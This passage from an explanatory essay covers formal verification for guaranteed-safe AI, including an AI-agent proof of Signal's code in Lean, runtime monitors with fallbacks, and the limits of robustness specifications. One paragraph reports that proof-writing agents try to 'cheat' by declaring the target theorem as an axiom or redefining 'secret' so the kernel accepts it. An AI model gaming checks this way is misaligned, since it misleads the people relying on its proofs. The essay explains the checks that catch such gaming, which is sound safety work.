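One answer is that a model can be safe without being precise. The car's model assumes a limit on the wind rather than predicting it, so engineers can choose a generous limit. A more generous limit requires the network to follow its prescribed steering formula more closely. If the limit is a wind shift of 1.5, the network may deviate from the formula by only 0.75 instead of 1.25. At 2.25 the allowance is zero, and above that the argument fails for every network. For a system as complicated as a human body, limits wide enough to be trustworthy may be too wide for anyone to prove anything.

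Another answer is to monitor the world while the AI runs and switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. This works if the fallback acts in time. A monitor that detects a gust of 1.5 can stop the car before the next gust, but the first may already have pushed it off the road. If the AI released a pathogen, the alarm would come too late.

### Six and a half million lines of proof

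In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of the plan's other main assumption, that people can rely on proofs an untrusted AI has found. The subject was libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in Signal and WhatsApp. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how AI agents proved security properties of its machine code in Lean:

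1. People and an AI agent wrote Signal's security goals as Lean specifications. Human experts reviewed every one, according to the DeepMind announcement that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.
2. The team also needed a Lean description of AArch64, the instruction set of the Arm processors in most phones. It defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory.
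3. A team of agents searched for proofs without human guidance. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it established the approved specification.
4. Agents then audited the result and marked about 1% of the code for people to look at again.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof in a four-week project. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that about 1.2 million lines concern the reasoning behind the protocol, and the other 5.3 million show that the machine code behaves as the specification requires. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust.

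The proof is about 6.5 million lines long, and a reader of Schneier's blog asked who was going to read it all. The kernel checks every line, so people need to read only the trusted part, which is less than about 30,000 lines.

The kernel alone is not enough protection against an agent that takes shortcuts to finish its task. In a similar project, agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code, and *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) notes that models still try to "cheat". For instance, an agent could declare the desired theorem as an axiom, or redefine "secret" so that everything is secret, and the kernel would accept the resulting proof. A separate check has to confirm that the theorem is the approved one and that it rests only on approved assumptions.

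The Signal result is strong evidence for the proof-finding part of the guaranteed-safety plan, but it hardly addresses Dickson's objection, which is about the model and the specification. Chaudhuri and colleagues had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Tom's Hardware quotes their main lesson as "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and most of their effort went into the specifications.

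### Why a protocol is easier to specify

Cryptographers have an advantage because many of their algorithms have published standards that fix the correct output for every input. Programmers rearrange the code for speed, so what ships looks quite different from the standard, as Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains. A proof can show that both compute the same function. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) proves this for an implementation of the cipher ChaCha20, using the standard RFC 8439 as the specification.

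Security goals are harder to state than a function, but cryptographers have worked on their definitions for decades. A typical definition of secrecy describes a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one and guesses which it was. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than a coin toss. This definition covers everything attackers could do within the stated limits, so it doesn't require a theory of what they want or how they think.

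The properties proved for Signal are more complicated but of the same kind. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes secret again after an attacker loses access to a device. Both hold because Signal keeps replacing its keys, and can be stated in terms of who knows which key at which time.

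The world model is also unusually good for a processor because, although a processor is a physical object, its designers built it to follow a written manual and its inputs are bits. There is no such manual for the human body, and no standard fixes the correct class of every possible photograph.

### What the Signal proof leaves out

The theorem is narrower than the claim that Signal is secure. It covers libsignal compiled for AArch64 Linux and, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out, represents the basic cryptographic components by contracts and assumptions. It would still hold if someone added code to the app that copied every message before encryption.

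Labels can leave out further conditions. PQXDH, the handshake that starts a Signal conversation, is called "post-quantum", so a user who reads only the label may expect all of it to withstand an attacker with a quantum computer. Libnanews notes that the label applies to the secrecy of messages, while the proof of who is at the other end still depends on a classical assumption.

A program can also meet its specification and still fail in a way the specification doesn't cover. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes how a change to the OpenSSL library in Debian, a version of Linux, made the library's keys easy to guess. The keys still worked, so a proof that decryption recovers the original message would have succeeded.

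A program that always gives the right answer can also leak secrets through its running time. Suppose it compares a guess with a secret code one character at a time and stops at the first difference. An attacker who measures how long it takes learns how many characters were right. Programmers avoid this by writing code whose running time doesn't depend on secrets, but compilers sometimes undo their work. In *Fast, constant-time, correct*, Bernstein (2025) contrasts a review of such failures with advertising that presents libcrux, a cryptographic library, as formally verified and "free of bugs".

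According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), DeepMind's team tested whether its specifications could distinguish good code from bad by putting two previously corrected bugs back into Signal's code. In both cases, the system produced a checked proof that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is much better evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents had given up. It shows that the specifications are not so weak that any program would satisfy them. But the team knew about both bugs beforehand, so the test can't show whether the specifications omit something that nobody has thought of.

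A second attempt would help here, because another group might specify the same goals differently. Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has a foundation that is working to verify Signal separately in a project called Signal Shot. Where the two sets of specifications differ, either at least one group has misunderstood something or the groups have made different choices, and people can then discuss which.

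### What a limit on pixels captures

Local robustness has a precise specification, but the specification matches what people want less closely than those in cryptography do. The usual property covers only changes that alter each pixel by at most a small amount. This limit suits sensor noise and attackers who have to keep changes invisible, but it leaves out many changes that people would consider harmless.

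Suppose a digit image has a white vertical stroke, 20 pixels tall, on a black background. If the stroke moves one pixel to the side, 20 pixels turn from black to white and 20 from white to black. Each of these pixels changes by 1, the maximum possible, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √40, or about 6.3. That is 21 times the radius of 0.3 that Tobler and colleagues used for digits. A certificate at that radius therefore doesn't cover the shifted image, even though most people couldn't tell it from the original.

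A larger limit doesn't solve the problem. If every pixel may change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the permitted inputs around any image include a uniformly grey one. No classifier can then be robust around both an image it labels a cat and one it labels a dog, because it would have to give the grey image both labels. Even at much smaller limits, the permitted inputs may include images whose correct class differs from the original's.

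A limit that looks tiny can still be too large. Suppose a network classifies medical scans, and an early tumour brightens 50 pixels by 0.02. A certificate for a healthy scan with a limit of 0.03 then proves that the network will also classify the scan with the tumour as healthy, which is a defect. In the extreme case, a network whose output doesn't depend on its input is perfectly robust everywhere. The margin in the running example is also constant, at 0.25 for every x.

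Verifiers can use the same methods to check some properties that are more meaningful. To cover changes in brightness, let each pixel be aᵢ + t, where aᵢ is its original value and t, which is the same for every pixel, ranges from -0.2 to 0.2. To cover a shift of up to one pixel, let each pixel be (1 - s)aᵢ + sbᵢ, where bᵢ is the value of its neighbour and s, also the same for every pixel, ranges from 0 to 1. Both formulas are linear, so they fit into the rows and bounds that Marabou uses, and each adds only one variable. They allow much larger changes than the usual box because all the pixels have to change together. But somebody has to anticipate each kind of change, and most kinds, such as dirt on a lens or a different camera angle, have no such simple formula.

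### Words as points

For text, the choice of distance is even less natural. A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a verifier can put a box around that list. Here are invented embeddings with two coordinates:

| Word | Embedding | Largest difference from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| good | (0.90, 0.40) | 0 |
| bad | (0.80, 0.30) | 0.10 |
| excellent | (1.10, 0.60) | 0.20 |

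With a limit of 0.05, the box around "good" contains no other word, so the certificate covers infinitely many points but no new sentence. With a limit of 0.15, the box also contains "bad", and a certificate would prove that the network gives "a good film" and "a bad film" the same rating. Any limit large enough to include "excellent" also includes "bad". Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates or more, but the same problem can also occur there, because training tends to place words that appear in similar contexts close together, and opposites often appear in similar contexts.

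A paraphrase may also have a different number of words, and then the box around the original sentence can't contain it. Developers can list acceptable substitutes for each word and check those instead. The certified property is then about actual sentences, but its value depends on how good the list is.

### The right property, wrongly written

People can also choose a suitable property but write it down incorrectly. Many image networks take rescaled pixel values as input, for example (pixel - 0.5)/0.25. A permitted change of 0.02 per pixel then becomes 0.08 at the network's input. If the specification uses 0.02 there instead, the certificate covers pixel changes of only 0.005, a quarter of what was intended.

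A worse mistake makes the property true of every network. If someone swaps an input's lower and upper bounds, requiring it to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, no input is permitted, so no counterexample exists. The verifier correctly answers UNSAT, and a sound checker correctly accepts the proof, which shows only that 0.6 is greater than 0.4.

Two simple tests catch many such errors. A program can confirm that the original image satisfies the input conditions, which rules out an empty box. Developers can also run the specification on a network that ought to fail it, as DeepMind did with the old bugs in Signal. For the scan, they could use a network that changes its answer when every pixel brightens by 0.01. This network would pass the specification with the wrong scale, which covers changes of only 0.005, and that would reveal the mistake. The test would not reveal that a limit of 0.02 is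 too large for a scan in which a tumour can be that faint, so the developers would have to ask a radiologist about the limit.
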